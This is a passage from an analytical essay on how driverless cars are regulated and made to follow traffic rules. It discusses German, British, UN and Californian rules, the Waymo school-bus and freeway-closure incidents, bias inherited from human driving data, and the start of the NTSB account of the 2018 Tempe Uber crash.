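Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also argued that the law can already deal with emergencies through the doctrine of necessity, which lets a person break a law to prevent a greater harm. They were answering Goodall, who had argued that cars need moral algorithms because laws cannot cover every emergency. Lin's example was a car that stops dead at a fallen branch because the law forbids it to cross a double yellow line, even though the other lane is empty and the cars behind may hit it. In California, a person who pleads necessity must have had no adequate legal alternative, must not have created a greater danger,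 and must have reasonably believed that the act was necessary. Judges routinely use legal reasoning to apply such doctrines to new cases. The law can therefore supply the standard, but an engineer still has to turn "greater danger" into something the car's planning software can calculate.

The theory led its proponents to think a parliament could reasonably require cars to give priority to pedestrians' safety in most circumstances, because pedestrians are the weaker party. It also led them to oppose letting buyers choose more or less altruistic software, and to want all the driverless cars in a territory to follow the same rules, as if they were one fleet.

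They defended pedestrian priority on the grounds that it favours no section of society, since anyone may walk one day and go by car the next. But someone who cannot afford a car, or a child who walks to school, spends far more time exposed to traffic than a commuter who drives from garage to garage. Pedestrian priority may still be right, but the reason would then be fairness to people who bear more of the risk, which seems to be a moral reason.

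Political minimalism also offers little basis for objecting to a community's bad priorities. If most people in a city rank fast journeys above pedestrians' lives, a policy that serves this ranking counts as good politics. Its defenders accept that anyone may still criticise such a policy morally, and they leave empirical research to establish what a community's ends are and how it ranks them. This leaves a large gap, because a legislature that overlooks the wheelchair users in its city has made a mistake about "our" ends that the political question itself would not reveal. Constitutions and courts exist partly to correct such mistakes, and the German rules for driverless cars show how they can do so.

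### Germany bans the weighing of personal traits

In 2016 the German transport ministry appointed an Ethics Commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its June 2017 report contained 20 rules. Under these rules, the state should license driverless systems only if they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. In an unavoidable crash, human life takes priority over animals and property. The best-known rule forbids any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

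This goes against the preferences of Moral Machine users, who strongly favoured the young, but it fits German constitutional law. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not treat innocent passengers as a mere means of saving other people.

The commission found it harder to decide how much the number of victims should matter. It forbade offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also held that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice bystanders. The members acknowledged that they had not agreed on every aspect of this problem. They thought a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to standardise it in advance.

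Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, turned part of the code into a technical requirement. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The law also requires a human "technical supervisor", who can remotely switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre. A federal authority approves the vehicle, and regional authorities approve the area where it operates.

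An engineer can follow much of this using the formula in Goodall's 2014 paper, which multiplied the severity of each outcome, s, by its probability, P. The law clearly rules out assigning a lower s to an old man's death than to a child's. It still allows the car to slow near a child because children are more likely to run into the road. This changes P and happens long before any choice between lives. Frailty is a harder case because a frail 80-year-old is more likely to die from the same impact than a healthy adult, so a planner that estimated this accurately would tend to steer away from her. Someone would have to decide whether that counts as predicting an injury or weighing a personal characteristic. The Munich planner described earlier avoids the problem because its harm formula leaves out age and sex.

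In September 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on connected and automated vehicles, which, unlike the German law, are not binding. The group said much more about how cars spread risk in ordinary traffic than about who should die in a dilemma. It recommended that cars adapt their behaviour to protect pedestrians and cyclists, who are more vulnerable, instead of expecting them to adapt to the cars. If a dilemma still arises for a car that always distributes risk fairly, the group thought that behaviour following from the same distribution could be acceptable. Its report also covered privacy, explainability and responsibility.

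### Britain's careful and competent driver

Great Britain compares the car with a description of a good driver. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets a "self-driving test", which a vehicle satisfies if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. It travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

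Because these definitions do not specify what is acceptable, the Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The transport secretary must consult bodies representing industry, road users and road safety when preparing the statement, and both Houses of the UK Parliament must approve it. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement is in effect.

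The Act also changes who is legally responsible for the driving. For each authorised vehicle, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, becomes the "authorised self-driving entity". It must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test, and regulators can penalise it if the vehicle breaks traffic rules. A person in a position to take control while the system drives is a "user-in-charge". The Act gives this person immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle is driven, subject to exceptions. Without this immunity, a commuter reading her emails could be prosecuted for a mistake by software she had no part in designing. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must deal with problems on the road.

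The government published ten draft safety principles on 17 June 2026. According to the consultation document, the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
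7. interact safely with all road users, especially vulnerable ones
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits it was designed for
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The sixth principle is that the car should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In an invented example, a fleet cuts injuries in a city from 100 a year to 70, but injuries to cyclists rise from 10 to 15. The fleet would probably fail this principle even though the roads are safer overall. The draft does not specify how large an increase is disproportionate. The tenth principle, which matters for networks that imitate people, is that any human driving data used to show that a vehicle is safe should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

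In *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), the UK government promised a standard higher than the average human driver's and set 9 September 2026 as the deadline for replies. The principles remain a draft until the government has considered the replies and Parliament has approved a final statement. The government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers.

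A careful driver can be much safer than an average one. Suppose drivers as a whole have 10 injury crashes over a given number of miles, while sober and attentive drivers have 6. A driverless car with 8 would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one.

A respondent to an earlier call for evidence and a participant in one of six public workshops both suggested writing collision figures into the standard, for instance by requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government gave several reasons for describing behaviour instead. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results. Collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive only after the transport secretary has had to decide whether to authorise the car. When asked what careful driving meant,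 workshop participants tended to describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, more than statistics.

A calculation shows how serious the shortage of data is. Suppose human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 200 million miles, which is roughly the British rate. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a fatal crash would be

e^(−n / 200,000,000)

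The chance that cars no safer than human drivers would go without a death falls to 5 per cent at about 600 million miles. A trial fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would therefore need 120 years without a death to show with reasonable confidence that it was safer than human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a numerical standard for injuries would need far fewer miles to test. The objection that numerical standards take too long to test will weaken as fleets grow.

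In deciding to test behaviour, the UK government assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. A driving examiner makes a similar inference about a learner after less than an hour on the road, and it usually works because people who can handle one junction can handle most others. Software, however, may drive excellently for weeks and then fail to detect a white trailer that any attentive person would have seen. The government will also have to assess the fleet's performance every year, which could reveal such failures, but only after some have happened.

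### What the United Nations has adopted

National rules create a problem for companies that want to sell the same car in several countries. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

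The forum voted on two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States is a party. The vote established the regulation, but each country decides whether to put all or part of it into national law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, predicted that the United States would almost certainly not copy the regulation into its own rules. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

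The other text is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is still a draft in treaty law. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which conflicts with this timetable.

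The rules require driverless cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the car's whole life, from design to use on the road. It must also show that its simulations are credible, monitor its cars in service, report safety problems to the authorities, and fit equipment that records what the automated system did. Under the draft that Sidley analysed, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and must aim to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot avoid, but the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

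The central element is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. For the taxi and the van, the manufacturer might claim that the car protects pedestrians it cannot yet see, because the planner slows the car whenever something blocks the view of a crossing. It would support this with simulations, track tests and street data. An assessor could ask whether the simulated children run out as suddenly as real ones, and demand more tests. If a taxi later nearly hit someone beside a van, the company would have to investigate and correct its argument. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of UN documents and session reports by GlobalAutoRegs, records that the drafts rely more on this kind of evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

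### Who fills in the numbers

A legislature can give engineers a moral rule they can implement, which supports the rules view. The German ban is precise enough that an inspector could check the code for a forbidden variable, and it applies to every manufacturer. It also has the public authority that Goodall and Lin wanted for such rules but could not supply.

On most other points, engineers and legislators are waiting for each other to decide. The developers of the distance formula, the rulebooks and the Munich planner left key numbers or priorities for society or its regulators to settle. The UN and British drafts offer only the standard "competent and careful", so for now the company has to choose W and defend its choice to an assessor.

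The phrase "careful and competent driver" gets much of its meaning from people outside the legislature, which supports the assemblage view. British officials have drawn up a list of behavioural competencies for driverless cars, based on the framework that driving examiners use for human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The two approaches may describe quite different drivers. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should explain, under UN guidance, how they determine and apply the standard. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let a manufacturer compare its car with either a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours.

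The choice of reference driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, and both a human driver and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in about 19 metres and misses the pedestrian. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 27 metres and hits her. A car that hits her fails when compared with the first driver but may pass when compared with the second, and a manufacturer could describe either driver as competent and careful. A court might prefer yet another standard after a serious crash.

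The legal rule still sets limits. Assessors who disagree about reaction times would all reject a car that drove through red lights, and Parliament could replace the general phrase with a number if their interpretations came to differ too much. The assemblage view explains why nobody can tell from the Act's wording exactly how a car will drive. On the public institutions view, some of the people who interpret that wording also have a public duty to give reasons and can lose their authority if they do it badly.

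### Captured regulators and slow laws

Critics of regulation worry about capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, and there are grounds for concern. The US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) lists the automotive industry among those who worked on the UN draft. The National Law Review told manufacturers that the British consultation was an important opportunity to help shape the requirements they will have to meet. The British government rejected a standard above "careful and competent" partly because it would delay deployment. Industry respondents had told it that nobody could define or measure a higher standard, while other respondents thought the proposed one too low for machines that never get tired.

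Industry influence alone does not amount to capture, because the companies may be right. They know how the systems fail, and a standard that differs from the UN's could keep safer cars off British roads. Without a regulator, the companies would set W alone, whereas the Act requires the transport secretary to consult road users and safety groups, and Parliament votes on the result. Consultation still does not give everyone equal influence, because a manufacturer can pay lawyers to propose amendments to all ten principles, while most pedestrians will never hear of the principles. Independent auditors and published crash data would help by letting outsiders check the companies' claims.

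The other common objection is that legislation is too slow for software that can change overnight. Germany took four years to get from its ethics code to a law. In Britain, the Law Commissions spent four years on their review, Parliament passed the Act in 2024, and the framework should be complete in late 2027. Canada's representative at the UN traced the origins of the new global rules back a decade.

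In June 2024, The Star's *UN* (2024) reported a UN official's view that work on regulation was advancing while the hype about driverless cars faded. It also reported the UN's forecast that the rules could be ready by mid-2026, which proved accurate when the forum voted in June 2026. But the article said that fully autonomous cars were still years away, although its photograph showed a Waymo minivan driving through an Arizona city with nobody at the wheel. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The rules may have arrived in time for Britain, where no such service yet operates on a large scale, but they came after driverless cars were already operating in Arizona.

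A better reply is that a general duty need not change with every software update. A company's duties to drive carefully and competently, keep its safety case up to date and report dangerous incidents still apply on the day it releases new code. An agency with powers over whole fleets, like California's, can also act much faster than a parliament. But this flexibility leaves companies and assessors making more of the decisions that, on the public institutions view, should belong to the public. A legislature can limit this by writing into law the few rules it has firmly decided on, as Germany did with personal traits, and reviewing the rest as evidence comes in. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation (FIA), likewise described the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework.

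## Whether good driving can be stated as rules

California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, the visibility, the traffic and the road. To state good driving as rules, engineers have to turn these words into something a car's planning software can calculate. Supporters of the rules view think engineers can do this well enough, and treat the remaining violations as faults to repair. Supporters of the assemblage view think such words become definite only when drivers, police officers, judges and neighbours apply them to particular streets.

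### Open terms, conflicts and customs

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of law its open texture. His example was a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people could argue about a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought better drafting could never remove all such doubts, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it comes up.

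An engineer can still make part of "reasonable" exact, for instance with the hard limit from the van example, which keeps the car slow enough to stop within the visibly clear distance. If that distance is d, the response time is ρ and the car brakes at b, its speed v must satisfy

vρ + v² / (2b) ≤ d

With 30 metres of clear road, a response time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car may drive at up to 58 km/h. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 49 km/h. The formula covers visibility and the road surface, but it would let the car drive at 58 km/h past ten-year-olds playing football on the pavement, because the road itself is clear. An engineer can add a rule for children near the kerb, then one for a ball that rolls out with no child in sight, then one for a man who is obviously drunk. Each rule improves the car's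 driving, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

Regulators also use open-ended terms. After a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution". NHTSA mentioned the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The speed limit was only one of the things it said it would examine, so a car could obey the limit and still be judged not cautious enough.

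Some rules break down when people follow them exactly. At an American junction with stop signs on all four sides, a driver who arrives at the same time as another gives way to the one on the right. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so all four must wait. People resolve this by waving or edging forward. The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's test cars got stuck at such a junction in 2009, because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely and they kept creeping forward. After watching how people behaved, Google's engineers turned this piece of negotiation into a rule by making the cars edge forward too, to show that they meant to go.

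Custom can also contradict the written rule. British drivers often flash their headlights to mean "after you", although the Highway Code says to flash them only to let others know you are there. Since 2022 the Code has also said that drivers turning at a junction should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) notes that the effect of this change on drivers' judgements is unclear. The researchers showed people pictures of junctions with and without low-cost crossing designs, such as a simple zebra pattern, and asked who had priority and whether they would yield. If the designs affect the answers, a pedestrian's priority in practice depends on the council's road markings as well as the Code.

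A supporter of the rules view can reply that a car doesn't need a perfect definition of "reasonable", because it can slow down whenever a situation is unclear. This works in many cases, but a car that slows every time will hold up traffic and may get hit from behind. Open texture also cannot explain every failure, since two of the best-documented patterns of violations by driverless cars in 2025 and 2026 involved rules that hardly anyone finds vague.

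### Stopping for a school bus

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from the side. In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped bus showing these signals must stop and remain stopped. The rule needs little interpretation, and it exists because children may be crossing the road.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about it. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought there had probably been other such incidents.

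NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and submitted on 10 December, describes the cause. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could therefore calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. The violations began after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, which made the cars more likely to classify themselves as obstructions.

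The rule for priority vehicles was sensible, and so was the goal of better prediction, but combining them caused the fault. In terms of the rulebooks described earlier, nobody had firmly ranked staying stopped for a school bus above getting out of its way. This gap did no known harm until another part of the software changed.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing an increase in cars passing school buses. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo counted 12 citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the fix before Waymo filed the recall.

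The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Topka asked whether the company had done so or planned to. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that five of the incidents took place in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of them may have involved cars still waiting for the update, because the installation took 12 days. Waymo declined to suspend service around schools and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

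A half-finished update could not explain later incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and, after another car had passed, a staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus, as did the car behind it.

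Six vehicles broke the law that morning, and five of them had human drivers. The taxi behaved better than those five until someone gave it the wrong answer. Reordering the rules would not have helped, because the software was applying the right rule to a false statement of fact. But an engineer could have made the taxi less dependent on the answer, for instance by programming it to stay stopped for as long as its own cameras detected a stop arm.

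Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a local television station that month that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Education Week (2026), which quoted him, said Waymo had not answered its questions about the failures. Both the safe encounters and the violations can be real. Waymo's comparison with human drivers may also be accurate, but so many people ignore the stop arm that doing better than they do is a low standard for a car that is supposed to obey the law.

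On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall's fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason: "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The same article reports that Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations.

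A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them less frequent, because the known incidents before it fell within about nine weeks, while the period after it included most of a school year. With invented figures of 18 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 27 in the 27 school weeks after it, 60 per cent came afterwards, yet the weekly rate fell by half. The fleet may also have met more buses as it grew. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is withheld from the public version of the document, and that opening a query is not a finding against the company. Even so, halving the rate would not be enough, because Waymo designed the fix to end this behaviour.

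Waymo's reply has its own weakness, because somebody has to notice a violation and issue a citation for it. Waymo counted 12 citations in its December filing, while Austin alone had documented 19 incidents, though these may not all have come from the same fault. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Still, the absence of citations since March is some evidence of improvement, particularly in Austin, where the buses have cameras that record passing vehicles and the district has strong reason to report violations.

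### Driving into closed lanes

The rule against driving into a closed lane is almost as clear, but it needs an exception because a driver may have to enter a coned-off lane to avoid a serious crash. The difficulty lies in recognising the closure and judging which dangers justify ignoring it.

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to another of Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. An internal committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it kept track of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving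 again the next day.

The filing gives two causes, joined by "and/or": the software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, and it did not register that it was entering a construction zone. To fix the first fault, an engineer has to change how the software ranks dangers, but a new ranking would not help if the software never registered the closure. The "and/or" leaves open how much each fault contributed. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so this problem, unlike the school bus one, does not seem to have come from a single bad release.

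A passenger, Elliot Slade, described such a ride in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In May, he and his fiancée were in a taxi that drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He said there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. It started updating the cars on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

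On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers drive across the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to slow it down. The two failures may have little in common technically, since the cones at a closure mark a fixed area and a traffic break moves along the road.

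California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It said the latest incidents had happened despite corrective measures taken since May. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that the ban covers testing as well as passenger service and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reported that the company might test there with safety drivers.

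The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* noted that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but the ban could still be reasonable. Construction workers have almost no protection, and because they are a small group, a fleet could become safer for nearly everyone while remaining dangerous to them. The draft British principle against disproportionate risk to any group would also address this problem.

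### California's rules for a fleet

The California DMV had adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles less than seven months before the ban. In a press release of 28 April, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it called them a comprehensive update of its rules. They allow heavy driverless trucks, which the state had previously prohibited, and give officials more ways to respond when a fleet drives badly.

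A driverless car has no driver to receive a traffic ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a Californian police officer who sees one apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. A ticket is meant to change one driver's behaviour, whereas a notice may reveal a fault in every car that runs the same software. A single notice could therefore lead to a correction across the state, but only if an officer sees the violation.

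*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulations also let the DMV restrict the size of a company's fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. Removing a company's permit is a much blunter measure. The California Assembly Transportation Committee noted in a background paper that Cruise, once a competitor of Waymo, had lost its permits for driverless testing and driverless passenger service. Waymo was the only company with a deployment permit, so removing that permit would have ended the state's driverless taxi service.

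The freeway ban looks like the kind of targeted restriction that the April regulations allow. Waymo's taxis continued to work on ordinary streets, where the company says it provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets. The DMV also made the cars safer for freeway workers by barring the cars from freeways, without examining any code. Supporters of the public institutions view would add that the DMV acted openly and gave its reasons and a condition for lifting the ban, which an engineer who changes a weight does not have to do.

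### Habits learned from human drivers

Training a network on human driving avoids having to define "reasonable" in advance. If the recordings show drivers slowing down near children playing football, the network can learn to do so without a special rule. It can also learn to exceed the speed limit and fail to yield at crossings, as people do.

UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* describes research that measured how human drivers treat pedestrians. Bhat, whose team at the university did the research, predicts that a driverless car trained on the footage "would replicate what we're seeing now" and yield less to men, to people with darker skin and to people who look homeless.

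Copying human drivers can even make their bias worse. In a hypothetical example, drivers yield to 60 per cent of pedestrians in one group and 45 per cent in another. A network trained to predict what a driver would do learns these figures. If an engineer then makes the car yield whenever the predicted chance of yielding is above 50 per cent, it always stops for the first group and never for the second. The gap between the groups grows from 15 percentage points to 100, although nobody wrote a rule about either group.

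*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested models directly. Some developers want to use general-purpose language models to guide driving, because these models seem to have the common sense that written rules lack. The study used two methods:

- For models that read text, the researchers compared driving scenarios that were identical except for a description of the pedestrian. A scenario might say only that someone is waiting to cross, and then the same scenario might add that the person is elderly.
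- For models that also process images, the researchers had each model estimate the pedestrian's characteristics and the conditions in the scene, and decide whether to yield. They then checked whether the decisions varied with those characteristics across scenes that the model itself had rated as similar.

Both kinds of model made decisions that depended on pedestrians' gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone and socio-economic status, though the type and degree of bias varied between models. When the study became news in September 2026, AutoSpies' *UK Study Claims Autonomous Vehicles Consider Race, Age, Disabilities And Gender* made the claim stronger by presenting it as a study of driverless cars. The researchers had tested language models that could guide such cars, not a commercial fleet.

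Another limitation of the text method is that a model may respond to a sentence about someone's religion because it stands out in a short description and seems to be there for a reason. A planner working from camera images would receive no such sentence. Some differences in treatment are also fair. An elderly or disabled person may need longer to cross, so a car has good reason to wait for them more readily, but it has no comparable reason to yield less to someone with darker skin.

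There is less evidence from cars on the road. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, reported on a Belgian test in which Tesla's system exceeded speed limits and overtook cyclists illegally. In the title, Woodard jokes that people do this too. But the system was supervised by a driver who was responsible for the car, and the test did not establish that the system learned this behaviour from recordings of human driving. It also misidentified road signs, which could explain some of the speeding even if no one was speeding in the recordings.

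Software that learns to drive from recordings of human drivers creates a problem for both main views. The rules view needs a standard from outside the recordings, because otherwise a network that perfectly copies drivers' unfair yielding has made no mistake. That standard is easy to write in this case: stop for anyone on a crossing, whoever they are. A rule filter could then override the network. The assemblage view correctly predicts that the software will pick up a community's habits. But that is a reason to write a rule against some of those habits, because observing that driving norms are social would not make the car stop for the pedestrian.

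### Who found the faults, and what would fix them

On the rules view, the school bus and construction cases show that a driverless car's faults can be found and fixed. Waymo's engineers could identify what had gone wrong, whether a wrong priority or a failure to recognise something, and change the behaviour of more than 3,000 cars in less than two weeks. No campaign to make human drivers stop for school buses could work as fast. If violations continued after a fix, that would mean the engineers had missed a cause and should look for it.

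On the assemblage view, the important fact is how much people outside Waymo had to do. A media report led NHTSA to open its first investigation. The Austin school district collected the evidence, asked Waymo to keep its cars away at school times, and reported violations after the company had announced a fix. When the second freeway fix failed to keep the cars out of closed lanes, a state agency banned them. The rule about school buses had been in the law throughout, and writing it more clearly would not have helped.

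This account needs some qualification, because Waymo reported in its filing that its own monitoring had identified the first known school bus event. The company also restricted freeway driving in April and May without an order from California. Waymo said it had notified the regulators itself (Quartz, 2026). A supporter of the assemblage view can rightly answer that Waymo's safety committees are people and institutions too, but if everyone who works on the software counts as part of the assemblage, no repair could be evidence against the view.

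The dispute can be tested by changing the software. If the rules view is right, the right change should end the violations, even if staff, procedures and streets stay as they were. Under the assemblage view, software changes should keep falling short until some of those things change too. Both patterns continued after a recall, which is evidence so far against a quick software fix but does not show that better software would fail.

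NHTSA could sort the school bus incidents after November 2025 by cause. Some may resemble the one on 12 January, in which a remote worker gave the wrong answer. Others may come from the old priority problem or from a failure to detect the bus's signals. What Waymo changed around March 2026 would also matter. If a software update ended the violations while remote staff worked as before, that would strongly support the rules view. The assemblage view would gain strong support if the violations ended because Waymo retrained those staff or sent its cars down other streets at school times. Investigators should use the buses' own cameras to measure violations per encounter with a stopped bus, because citations also depend on how closely anyone is watching.

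The freeway case is harder to judge because Waymo changed its software and its operations at about the same time. Even with a perfect record afterwards, no one could have told which change had worked. To find out, the company would need to try them separately as well as together. The table gives two invented sets of results, in wrongful entries per 1,000 closures the cars encounter.

| Possible result | Neither change | New software only | Better closure information only | Both changes |
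|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software does most of the work | 20 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| The changes work only together | 20 | 18 | 17 | 2 |

Both sets start at 20 and end at 2. Waymo could reasonably treat closed lanes as a software problem if it got the first set. In the second, neither change achieves much alone, so the improvement would be emergent in the sense introduced earlier. A company could make this comparison in simulation, or on freeways with a trained driver ready to brake, without putting construction workers at the same risk again.

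## What crashes show about causes and responsibility

Nobody can rerun a fatal crash with one thing changed, so investigators have to reconstruct what happened and estimate what would have happened otherwise. They have done this in detail for a death in Tempe, Arizona, and a serious injury in San Francisco, and have begun to for a minor injury in Santa Monica.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe when a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental driving system hit and killed her. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to show how the software classified Herzberg as she crossed.

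| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
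| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

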